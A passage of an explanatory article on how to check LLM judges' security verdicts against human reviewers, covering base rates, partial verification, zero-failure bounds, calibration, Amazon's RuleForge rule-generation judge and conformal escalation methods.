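# Checking AI security verdicts against human reviewers before relying on them

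## What a security verdict claims and how it can be checked

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now help check software for security flaws. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets an attacker do something the software's owner never meant to allow, such as reading other customers' data or taking over the machine that runs the program. Companies look for these flaws by having engineers read each other's code, running automated scanners that search for suspicious patterns, and rewarding outside researchers who send in reports. These methods produce more material than people have time to read, which is the main reason companies have models read some of it.

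A model that gives a verdict on a piece of code, an alert, a bug report or another model's output is called an LLM judge. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge as a function. Its inputs are the item, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and its output is a score, a ranking or a choice, with an explanation if the user wants one. The paper identifies 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering up to August 2025, of which 27 dealt with generated code and only one with explanations of vulnerabilities. Security is also harder to judge than most subjects. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) points out that code that doesn't work fails a test or crashes, while a vulnerability can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

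### Three jobs

The most direct job is finding flaws. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes just-in-time vulnerability prediction, in which a model classifies a commit (one recorded change to a codebase) as introducing a vulnerability or not when a developer submits it. The model uses the commit itself, its message and the development history. Other tools search whole projects and list suspected flaws.

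Developers also use LLMs to decide which alerts from static analysis tools to discard. These tools examine code without running it and raise many false alarms. A verdict that an alert is false, or that code is safe, is a dismissal if nobody investigates further.

Models also rate severity. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight judgments about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10 and then into a level from None to Critical. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws. Each report had a score that the vendor and the researcher had agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt matched the agreed level for 49.58% of the reports, while answering "Medium" every time would have matched 39.17%. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1,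 so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. But the errors were clearly skewed upward, with at least 45% of the reports rated too high under every prompt.

### One execution against all of them

"This is a flaw" and "this is safe" are opposite answers to the same question, but they need very different evidence.

One run in which a program writes past the end of an array, a common kind of memory error, proves that the program can do so. Anyone can repeat the run, and the proof holds even if the person or model that proposed it didn't understand why it works. The claim that the program never writes past the end of the array covers every input and every state the program can reach, so a thousand runs without such a write don't prove it.

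Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that confirming a bug from a scanner alert takes one feasible execution that triggers the error, while dismissing the alert means claiming that no such execution exists. An LLM can write a plausible explanation for a dismissal, but the explanation alone can't show that the error is impossible.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about testing decades ago, in a lecture called *On the reliability of programs*. His university had a computer that multiplied 27-bit numbers, which makes 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications a second, trying each once would take 2^40 seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. He proposed studying the program's internal structure instead of treating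 it as a black box, and using that structure to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too.

Sometimes that argument is short. Li and colleagues give the example of a check just before an array access, which may guarantee that the access is safe for every possible index, however the program arrived at the index. So in some cases people can show that a specific piece of code is safe with respect to a specific property. To do so, they need an argument that covers every execution, and they need to check that argument. A judge's one-word verdict provides neither the argument nor the check, and a paragraph of reasoning provides at best an unchecked argument.

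The asymmetry affects the three jobs differently. A flaw-finder's useful output is the flag, which somebody can try to confirm. An alert-sorting tool saves reviewers time only when it dismisses alerts, and those dismissals are hard to check.

Severity ratings contain both kinds of claim. Feng and colleagues describe a low score as a claim of absence because it requires that no worse route to harm exists, which a bug report rarely establishes. A high score requires only one plausible route to serious harm. Their benchmark had 25 reports rated Low, and when the prompt included an example report, no model identified more than one of them as Low. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, made a similar mistake on a report about a missing password check when a user changes an e-mail address. It inferred that the flaw allowed a full account takeover, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored it 6.1,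 compared with 3.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database.

### Scoring a judge

Suppose an LLM judge reviews all 1,000 code changes a project receives, and 20 of them are vulnerable. The base rate, the share of items under review that are really vulnerable, is 2%.

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real flaws that the judge flags. If recall is 90%, the judge flags 18 of the 20 vulnerable changes and misses 2. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the judge flags. If that is 10%, the judge also flags 98 of the 980 harmless changes. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real flaws. Here the judge flags 116 changes in total and 18 are vulnerable, so precision is 15.5%. The judge passes the other 884 changes, 2 of which are vulnerable.

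If 200 of the 1,000 changes are vulnerable instead, the same judge flags 180 real flaws and 80 harmless changes, so its precision rises to 69%. It passes the other 740 changes, 20 of which are vulnerable. The table also includes a project in which half the changes are vulnerable, as in many test sets but no real project.

| Vulnerable changes in 1,000 | Flagged | Real flaws among the flagged | Precision | Passed | Vulnerable among the passed | Accuracy of always answering "safe" |
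|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 116 | 18 | 15.5% | 884 | 2 | 98% |
| 200 | 260 | 180 | 69.2% | 740 | 20 | 80% |
| 500 | 500 | 450 | 90.0% | 500 | 50 | 50% |

The last column shows why plain accuracy is misleading. In the first project, a program that returned "safe" for every change without reading any of them would be right 98% of the time. The judge catches 18 of the 20 flaws but is right only 90% of the time, because it also raises 98 false alarms.

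Security researchers have long known about the effect of low base rates. In a 2000 paper, Stefan Axelsson argued that detecting intrusions takes a low false alarm rate as well as high recall. Erbacher (2022) revisits that paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and complains that people still don't have a clear idea of how low the false alarm rate has to be. In the example of 20 vulnerable changes in 1,000, with recall fixed at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% for half the flags to be real, and to about 0.2% for nine in ten to be real.

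Published results can hide all of this. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) criticizes earlier evaluations for using artificially balanced data, which included commits that introduced or fixed vulnerabilities but left out ordinary commits unrelated to security. Its own dataset has more than a million commits from the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg, and only a small fraction of them introduced vulnerabilities. The paper attributes most of the gap between results on idealized and realistic data to that imbalance, and reports that standard techniques for training on imbalanced data didn't help. A judge with 90% precision on a balanced test, as in the table's bottom row, could have only 15.5% precision on the project in the top row.

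Many judges also give a confidence with each verdict. A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. Siddiq and colleagues tested this by having three models write code and then estimate the probability that the code was secure. In 33.9% of all GPT-4o-mini samples, the model stated at least 80% confidence, but the tests marked the code as not secure. The models were small or older, and they were judging their own work. The tests also counted code that didn't function as not secure, which raises the figure. Still, a team that skipped review for every sample rated 80% or higher would have accepted that third of the output without review.

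Good calibration doesn't make a judge useful either. A judge that gave every change in the first project a 2% chance of being vulnerable would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a reviewer choose what to read. Researchers therefore report both the expected calibration error, which summarizes the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual rates, and AUROC, a ranking measure that shows whether flaws tend to get higher scores than harmless items.

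Calibration also depends on the base rate. In the first project, 882 of the 884 "safe" verdicts (99.8%) are correct, so the judge would be well calibrated there if it attached 99.8% confidence to each. In the second project, the same confidence would imply about 2 missed flaws among 740 passed changes, but there would be 20.

### Where the right answers come from

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that somebody knows which changes are vulnerable. The reference standard is whatever researchers take as the truth when they score a judge. It may be an expert's label, a working exploit, a crash, a later fix or a proof.

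There is often a good standard for the vulnerable items, since an exploit either works or doesn't. For the harmless ones, researchers mostly rely on a proxy. *SAGA* (2026), which tests a security scanner on commits that fixed known vulnerabilities, treats the code after each fix as secure. Siddiq and colleagues count code as secure when it does its job and a set of prepared exploits fails against it. Both choices are reasonable for an experiment, but they label code with an undiscovered flaw as safe and would score a judge that spotted the flaw as raising a false alarm.

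Expert labels have problems too, because people disagree with one another. According to Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, researchers commonly evaluate a judge by measuring its agreement with people, whose preferences they often treat as the gold standard. But the e-mail flaw that the National Vulnerability Database scores at 3.5 is scored 8.1 on Huntr, and Feng and colleagues found that the two sources differed on three of the four reports they compared.

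Some studies use another model as the standard. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) ran detectors on real projects, sampled up to 300 reports per tool and project, and had OpenAI's coding model Codex assess the resulting 6,442 reports. Its precision estimates are therefore the share of reports that Codex judged correct. Using a model is practical at this scale, and the study's finding of high false discovery rates may well be right, but models can share blind spots. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had several models rate more than 31,000 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and found that the models tended to get many of the same ones wrong, and that combining their answers helped only a little.

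### Reviewing only the alerts

In practice, people review what the judge flags, as intended, but this makes it harder to assess later how good the judge is.

In the earlier project with 20 vulnerable changes, reviewers work through all 116 flagged changes and find 18 real flaws, so they know the precision is 15.5%. They don't know the recall, which is 18 divided by the total number of real flaws, because nobody has counted the flaws among the 884 passed changes. Recall is 90% if there are 2 and 9% if there are 182. The reviewers would see the same 116 alerts and 18 flaws in both cases, so checking the alerts more carefully wouldn't show them which case they were in.

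This is called partial verification. People check only some of the verdicts, usually the positive ones, so they never count the errors among the rest. It is common in medicine, where few patients with a normal scan will agree to a biopsy, and medical researchers have studied it for decades. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that checking only the positives generally makes sensitivity (recall) look too high and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) look too low. The project is an extreme case, because anyone who used the reviewed changes alone would calculate a recall of 18 out of 18, or 100%, and a false positive rate that is also 100%, since every harmless change in the reviewed set is there because the judge flagged it.

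*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which doctors checked a few of the negatives. Of 500 hypothetical patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of those and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Counting only the patients with biopsies gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%. But those 5 came from a tenth of the normal group, so they represent about 50 ill patients, and the 50 from the abnormal group represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

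The correction works only if the checked negatives resemble the unchecked ones. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) improves on one family of corrections, all of which assume that the missing data are what statisticians call "missing at random". Roughly, this means that whether a case gets checked may depend on the test result and other recorded facts, but not on anything unrecorded that is also related to the disease. An engineer who opens a few passed changes because they look odd breaks this assumption. A better remedy, which Cronin and Vickers describe, is to arrange before collecting the data to check a random sample of the negatives. For an LLM judge, that means picking passed changes at random and reviewing them as thoroughly as the flagged ones.

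If flagged changes get an attempted exploit and passed changes get a quick read, the two groups have different reference standards. Using the better standard for the flagged changes makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. The radiology review describes a similar case in a study of lung scans. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results, 57 had the gold-standard test, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on the absence of any later sign of a clot. The software equivalent of that weaker standard is treating a passed change as safe because nobody has since reported a bug in it.

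### How much a clean sample proves

When the judge is good, a random sample of the changes it passed will usually contain no misses. Suppose 2 of the 884 passed changes are vulnerable and reviewers draw 100 at random. There is a 79% chance that they find neither, and they would then estimate recall at 100%. If they found one, it would count as about 9 among all 884, and the estimate would fall to 67%. The true recall is 90%, but no result from a sample of this size would give that estimate.

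Cronin and Vickers show the same instability in their example. With 2 missed cases among the 40 checked patients, the corrected sensitivity is 77%. With 1 it is 87%, and with none it is 100%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that had no missed cases in its data and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

So after a clean sample the sensible thing to report is a limit on the failure rate. If a fraction p of the passed items is vulnerable, the chance that n random checks all come up clean is (1 − p)^n. Find the p at which that chance is 5%, and any higher rate would have produced a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The answer is the zero-failure bound:

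p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 7.2% for 40 clean checks, 5% for 59, and 0.1% for 2,995. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound for n clean checks is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut, for n above 30, to surgeons who had started reporting operations with no complications. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in trials.

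The bound is weak when flaws are rare. Fifty-nine clean checks show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the passed changes are vulnerable, but only 2% of the original 1,000 changes were vulnerable. A team that drew 59 of those 1,000 at random, without using the judge, would have about a 30% chance of finding no vulnerable changes. The team needs 149 clean checks to bring the bound under 2% and have evidence that the passed changes are less likely to be vulnerable than the original 1,000.

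Using the bound to establish recall is harder still. After 100 clean checks the bound is just under 3%, which allows for about 26 vulnerable changes among the 884, and so a recall as low as 41%. To show a recall of 90% or better, the reviewers would have to show that the judge had missed no more than two flaws. With a correction for the finite size of the pile, that takes 558 clean checks, nearly two thirds of everything the judge had passed. A larger project can check a smaller share of its passed changes, because the number of checks needed for a given failure rate hardly grows with the size of the pile. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks whether there are 100,000 passed changes or ten million.

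An attacker needs only one wrong "safe" verdict, and even a very low error rate per item can leave one somewhere in a project. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is right with probability p, the chance that the whole program is right is about p^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. If each "safe" verdict in the first project is right with probability 882/884 (about 99.8%), and the errors are independent, the chance that all 884 are right is about 14%.

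The bound also applies only to the set of changes the sample was drawn from. In the example, with the same judge, raising the share of vulnerable changes from 2% to 20% raised the failure rate among passed changes from 0.2% to 2.7%. A team that had established a 0.1% bound on one codebase would have to check a new sample for another.

Finally, the formula holds only if reviewers recognize every vulnerable change they check. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask of any claim of "zero events" how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The zero-failure bound accounts only for the number of cases. If reviewers notice only half of the flaws, 59 clean checks support a limit of about 10%, not 5%.

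## Amazon's RuleForge: testing confidence scores and escalating doubtful cases

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses an LLM judge in its security work and has published some measurements of how reliable the judge's confidence is. The system, RuleForge, writes detection rules. Each rule is a pattern that a program compares with incoming web requests to spot attempts to exploit one known vulnerability. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flaw in an add-on for the project-tracking software Jira that let attackers read files on the server by putting "../../" in a request. The rule checks that the request goes to the add-on's page and that its query contains "../../".

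In 2025 the US National Vulnerability Database published over 15 times more high-severity vulnerabilities than an internal Amazon team could write rules for. RuleForge therefore uses AI models to write the rules and to judge them. A verdict that a rule is good is hard to confirm for the same reason as a verdict that code is safe.

### From draft to deployment

RuleForge starts from a structured description of a vulnerability, written for the open-source scanner Nuclei. It generates five candidate rules in parallel and gives each up to five attempts to pass a series of checks.

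For the first check, the model writes ten test requests, seven malicious and three harmless, and a rule has to classify at least eight correctly. Amazon allows two errors because the model sometimes mislabels its own tests. A rule that flagged everything would score seven and fail, but a rule that flagged all the attacks and two of the three harmless requests would pass. This is a weakness because Amazon most wants to avoid false alarms, which mark ordinary users as attackers. The vulnerability descriptions contain examples of attacks but no harmless requests that look like attacks, so the model has little to base hard tests on.

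Next comes the judge, which answers two questions about each rule:

- What is the probability that the rule misses some of the malicious requests in the vulnerability's description?
- What is the probability that the rule targets something that merely correlates with the vulnerability?

RuleForge subtracts each of the judge's answers from one to get the rule's sensitivity and specificity scores, so answers of 0.3 and 0.2 become scores of 0.7 and 0.8. The rule needs at least 0.5 for sensitivity and 0.7 for specificity. If either score is too low, RuleForge adds the judge's reasoning to the prompt for the next attempt.

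To test the judge, Garg and colleagues multiplied the two scores into one overall confidence, which is 0.56 in this example. A rule that passes the thresholds can have a lower product than one that fails. For example, a rule with scores of 0.5 and 0.7 passes with a product of 0.35, while a rule with 0.9 and 0.65 fails with a product of 0.585. The test results are therefore only indirect evidence about the thresholds RuleForge applies.

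RuleForge runs the rules that pass against a random sample of up to five billion real web requests a month and keeps those that match between 10 and 500 IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). It looks up those addresses in threat intelligence sources, including Amazon's own MadPot, and the rule passes if these sources label more than 70% of the addresses as malicious. This check covers rules that don't inspect the body of a request. It is resource-intensive, so the judge, which uses fewer resources, also filters rules before they reach it.

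Finally, security engineers review each surviving rule. Amazon limits how many vulnerabilities it feeds into RuleForge so that the engineers can keep up. The paper doesn't report how many rules the engineers rejected, which would have been the most useful number for this question. The engineers never see the rules that the judge turned down, so this is another case of partial verification.

### Calibration error and ranking

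A reliability diagram shows whether a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by stated confidence, then plot the share of correct verdicts in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the judge is perfectly calibrated and fall below it if the judge is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

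ECE = Σ (items in bin ÷ all items) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is the calculation for 100 invented rules.

| Stated confidence | Rules | Good rules | Share good | Gap | Gap × share of all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 32 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.17.

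AUROC measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good rule has a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The invented judge scored 60 good and 40 bad rules, which make 2,400 pairs of one good and one bad rule. The good rule scores higher in 884 pairs and ties in 892, so the AUROC is (884 + 446) ÷ 2,400, or about 0.55, which is barely better than chance.

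RuleForge's judge also had an ECE of 0.17, on 100 generated rules, but its AUROC was 0.75, meaning it ranks a good rule above a bad one in about three out of four pairs. That is useful for deciding which rules should get a resource-intensive check, but too weak to justify skipping the check.

The sample of 100 examples is also small. If half of the rules were good, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC would be about 0.65 to 0.85 by the usual approximation. Chance alone pushes the ECE upward. A perfectly calibrated judge tested on 100 examples spread evenly over ten bins would still have an ECE of about 0.10 on average, so part of the 0.17 may be noise.

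Amazon built the judge into RuleForge in August 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model is now several generations old, and a newer one may well do better.

### What counted as a good rule

To calculate these figures, Garg and colleagues used the IP reputation check to label the 100 rules, counting a rule as correct if more than 70% of the addresses it matched had a bad reputation.

That standard has the advantage of being based on real traffic, with no input from a language model. But it provides almost no information about missed attacks. A rule that caught one attack in ten would pass if the few addresses it matched were malicious. Half of the judge's confidence is an estimate of sensitivity, which the standard doesn't measure.

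The reputation check is also a loose test of specificity. A rule can pass when 29% of its matches come from addresses with no bad reputation. A rule that matched a general habit of attackers, unrelated to the vulnerability, could also pass, although the judge's second question is meant to catch this. Conversely, a correct rule would fail if most of the attacks it caught came from newly hijacked machines that nobody had reported yet. The AUROC of 0.75 measures how well the judge predicts the result of the reputation check. There is little evidence on how well the judge predicts an engineer's opinion.

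### Nine rules and fifty vulnerabilities

Garg and colleagues compared the judge's written reasoning with that of human experts for nine rules. The reasoning matched for six of them. In one match, the human noted that a pattern for detecting database attacks was too loose, and the judge explained that it would catch any query parameter containing a single quote.

The RuleForge paper acknowledges that six matches out of nine is indistinguishable from chance. Coin flips would produce six or more matches about 25% of the time. The 50% baseline is also somewhat arbitrary, since it isn't obvious how often two written explanations would agree by luck. The other three cases are more worrying than the overall match rate, because in all of them the judge was too confident and missed limitations that the humans had found.

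A separate experiment gives better evidence that the judge is useful. Amazon generated rules for 50 vulnerabilities in two runs, each allowing five retries per rule. In the first run, only made-up test requests decided whether to accept a rule, and the model's only feedback was the number of tests it had passed. The second run added the judge's scores and reasoning. It produced the same number of good rules, with 67% fewer "false positives" and 71% fewer rules that matched no addresses at all. A false positive here seems to mean an accepted rule that turned out to be bad. In the terms used for code, these correspond to missed flaws, because the judge had approved the rules.

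Keeping all the good rules while dropping two thirds of the bad ones is a good result for a filter, but the paper gives percentages without counts. The second run also changed two things at once, so the improvement could come from rejecting bad rules, the feedback, or both. Repeated attempts also give a bad rule several chances to pass by luck. If it had a one in five chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The feedback should make later attempts better, but it also steers them toward whatever the judge accepts, so accuracy measured on ordinary drafts may not carry over to drafts that a model has revised to pass the judge.

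### Asking for flaws

Before settling on the two questions, Amazon asked the model to state its confidence in each rule while writing it. The scores stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 and didn't help separate good rules from bad ones.

Other researchers have found the same thing outside security. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested four models as judges of which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The models' numerical confidence scores had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 on every combination of model and main benchmark, which is no better than guessing which verdicts were right. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B looked well calibrated, with an ECE of only 0.059, because it was right 87% of the time and its average stated confidence was close to that, but its scores still couldn't be used to pick out the wrong verdicts.

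RuleForge's judge had better AUROC and ECE when Amazon asked it about problems with a rule than when Amazon asked whether the rule was correct. It also did better with specific questions, based on conversations with the engineers about what they look for, than with generic ones about false positives and false negatives. Garg and colleagues recommend telling the model to act as a critic, because language models tend to be overconfident and to agree with whatever they are shown. RuleForge also calls for caution because Claude models both write and judge the rules, and models are known to favor their own output.

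### Recalibrating a score

If a judge is right 64% of the time when it assigns a confidence of 0.9, the obvious fix is to replace 0.9 with 0.64. Recalibration does this systematically. It uses items with known answers to fit a function that turns the judge's scores into more realistic probabilities, without changing the judge itself.

Platt scaling uses a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

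new score = σ(a × logit(old score) + b)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and σ is its inverse, which turns the result back into a probability. A small a moves the scores closer together, and b shifts them all up or down. Fitting the curve to the 100 invented rules above gives an a of about 0.17 and a b of about 0.23. The fitted curve turns 0.9 into 0.65, 0.6 into 0.57 and 0.3 into 0.52. Temperature scaling is a simpler version without b.

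Isotonic regression requires only that a higher old score never gets a lower new one, so it doesn't assume a particular curve. Where the data break that order, it averages neighboring groups until the order holds. For the invented rules, it would replace the three scores with 0.64, 0.60 and 0.50. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 scores from expert panels to apply the method to three models that graded medical diagnoses more harshly than doctors did. The correction raised the grades but also squeezed them into a narrower range, because 5 was still the top grade.

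Isotonic regression is flexible, so it can overfit when there is little data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several calibration methods and found that isotonic regression overfitted when the judges' scores took only a few distinct values, and that Platt scaling was the safest default.

Neither method adds information to the judge's scores. Platt scaling with a positive a is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of the scores and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The invented judge's scores would now reflect how little information they carry. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found the same limit when it corrected LLM scores with ratings from workers. Isotonic regression almost eliminated the average error, but so did ignoring the judge and always predicting the same value.

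### When the base rate changes

A recalibrated score still depends on the base rate. Suppose a team recalibrates a judge on a test set in which half of the code changes are vulnerable. Among changes with a score of 80%, four are vulnerable for every harmless one. The team then uses the judge on a project where only 2% of changes are vulnerable, or 20 for every 980 harmless ones. If vulnerable and harmless changes look the same to the judge as before, the new odds are

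4 × (20 ÷ 980) = 0.082

That is a probability of about 7.5%. The judge still says 80%.

A team that knows the new base rate can make this correction itself. But the calculation assumes that only the mix has changed, and a new project usually brings different code and different kinds of mistakes too. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that without some such assumption, no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task using only unlabelled data from it. Two tasks can produce the same items and scores but have errors in different places, so a team needs labels to tell them apart.

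They also tested the problem on 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, summaries and code generation. Platt scaling fitted on one task did harm on another task in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in 9%. Labels from the new task clearly worked better than labels from a different one, though the exact rates may not carry over because most of the judges were small models and none of the tasks was a security review.

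A model's calibration can differ greatly between kinds of security code. When Siddiq and colleagues moved from short standalone programs to patches for real repositories, the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4o-mini's security confidence rose from 0.41 to 0.70, and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.16 to 0.72. A team that had tested Gemini only on the standalone programs would have thought it fairly well calibrated.

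### Choosing when to escalate

In RuleForge, a low score leads to a rewrite, and engineers review everything that passes. To save the engineers' time, a company would have to escalate only the doubtful verdicts and accept the rest without review. It would then need a confidence threshold and a reason to trust it.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for choosing one. Its judges pick the better of two summaries or chatbot answers, and the aim is to match most people's choice.

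1. Collect a calibration set of items that people have already labelled. The main experiments used 500.
2. Run the judge on each item and record its verdict and its confidence.
3. Choose a tolerated disagreement rate, α, and an error level, δ, which is the accepted chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a bad threshold.
4. Start with a very high threshold. Count the verdicts at or above it and how many of them disagree with the human label.
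5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still turn up with probability δ.
6. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

If there are no disagreements, step 5 gives the zero-failure bound from the previous section, but with an error level of δ instead of 5%. The table shows an invented example with α and δ both set to 10%.

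| Confidence threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | 120 | 7 | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.85 | 180 | 14 | 7.8% | 11.0% |

The team would choose 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate is still under 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. Stopping at the first threshold that fails also matters, because a team that tried hundreds and kept the lowest one that passed would sometimes choose one that had passed by luck.

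With probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted verdicts will disagree with people at a rate of at most α. This holds even if the judge is poor or badly calibrated, though a poor judge will have very few verdicts accepted. The guarantee requires new items to come from the same source as the calibration set, and the search works well only if disagreement generally falls as confidence rises.

Escalated items can go to a stronger model before a person. Jung and colleagues calibrated each model on the items that earlier models had escalated, and divided δ among the models so that the overall guarantee still held. To get better confidence scores, they prompted each model several times with examples of different people's choices and averaged the results. This cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 on one benchmark.

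They then repeated the procedure 1,000 times on a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42% of runs. Choosing the threshold from the observed rate, without an upper bound, met it in 47.5%. The full method, with three models, met it in 90.8%, consistent with the guarantee of at least 90% that comes from setting δ = 10%. However, it decided only 55.7% of the items.

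In another test, the calibration set and the new items contained answers from different chatbots, and the method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though the questions came from the same website. An attacker who can submit code has a reason to look for code that the judge will confidently pass, and a calibration set drawn from ordinary submissions does not represent such code.

### Successors in 2026

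Newer work mostly tries to accept more verdicts or cover more kinds of question. SCOPE, for example, replaces the upper bound with a running total. Each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set adds α, each wrong one subtracts 1 − α, and the final total must be at least 1. With α at 10% and no errors, ten accepted verdicts are enough, compared with 22 under Jung and colleagues' rule at δ = 10%. But SCOPE's guarantee is weaker because it limits the average error rate over possible calibration sets, so any particular team could exceed the limit. On one benchmark of chatbot answers, SCOPE kept the error rate just under 10% while accepting between 25% and 54% of verdicts, depending on the model. Using raw confidence as the threshold gave error rates of 18% to 25%.

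*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that pick the best of many answers. With more candidates, high confidence stopped being a reliable sign of agreement, and the success rate of a single threshold fell from 82% with five candidates to 50% with 20. Narrowing the candidates to a shortlist first raised it above 90%. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) extends the approach to several expert judges, again by abstaining when they are unsure.

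The method closest to a security verdict judges whether a factual answer is true or false. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge model whose confidence is too low searches the web and tries again, and abstains only if its confidence is still too low. At a tolerated error rate of 20%, this raised the share of questions that one model could decide on one benchmark from 7% to 82%. At 5%, no model decided more than 21% of questions on any benchmark, or more than 2% on the two hardest. The method searches over many pairs of thresholds, but the proof covers only a pair fixed in advance. The paper includes a stricter version that corrects for the search over thresholds.

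### Agreement and truth

Jung and colleagues' method guarantees agreement with people. That is the right goal when the question is which summary people prefer, but a verdict on whether code is vulnerable can match the reviewers' verdict and still be wrong.

If a reviewer and a judge both overlook the same flaw, the calibration set records an agreement, and the method becomes more likely to accept the judge's verdicts on similar code. If the judge disagrees with reviewers on at most 5% of accepted verdicts and the reviewers are wrong on 3% of them, the judge could be wrong on as many as 8%.

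Even with perfect reviewers, a guarantee about overall agreement is nearly worthless when flaws are rare. If 2% of changes are vulnerable, a program that always answers "safe" with full confidence will agree with the reviewers about 98% of the time. With a target of 95% agreement and 500 labelled changes, it would normally be allowed to dismiss every change, including the vulnerable ones.

A team could avoid this by calibrating the "safe" verdicts separately, with a tolerance far below the base rate. Under the zero-failure bound, a tolerance of 0.1% with δ = 10% would require about 2,300 accepted "safe" verdicts with no misses.

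The calculations don't depend on where the labels come from. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* used known correct answers instead of preferences, although another model decided whether each answer matched. A team could use working exploits as labels for "this is a flaw" verdicts, and the guarantee would then be about exploits. For "safe" verdicts, the label would usually still be a reviewer's opinion, so the guarantee would cover agreement with that opinion.

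## Scanner alerts: comparing model verdicts with reviewers' labels

Scanner alerts are a convenient test for an LLM judge because developers already review them by hand. A company that keeps the reviewers' labels can check how often a model would have agreed with them. The Chinese technology company Tencent has let researchers do this with alerts on its advertising software.

### Why scanners raise false alarms

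A static analyser can't try every input, so it analyses a simplified model of the program. To avoid missing flaws, it often assumes that every path through the code can run. In *ZeroFalse*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) attribute false alarms to this assumption, inaccurate models of library code, and poor handling of the checks that developers write themselves.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a public test suite. A program stores text from a user's request in a table under one key. It then reads a fixed, harmless string from a different key and puts it into a system command. Two popular scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, both wrongly warned that an attacker could inject a command, because neither kept track of which key held which value.

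The fact that decides whether an alert is correct is sometimes far from the flagged line. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert about the web server nginx, which copies the name of an error level into a 2,048-byte buffer. The scanner treated the name as having no length limit and reported a possible overflow. But the names are in a table elsewhere in the code, and the longest is six bytes.

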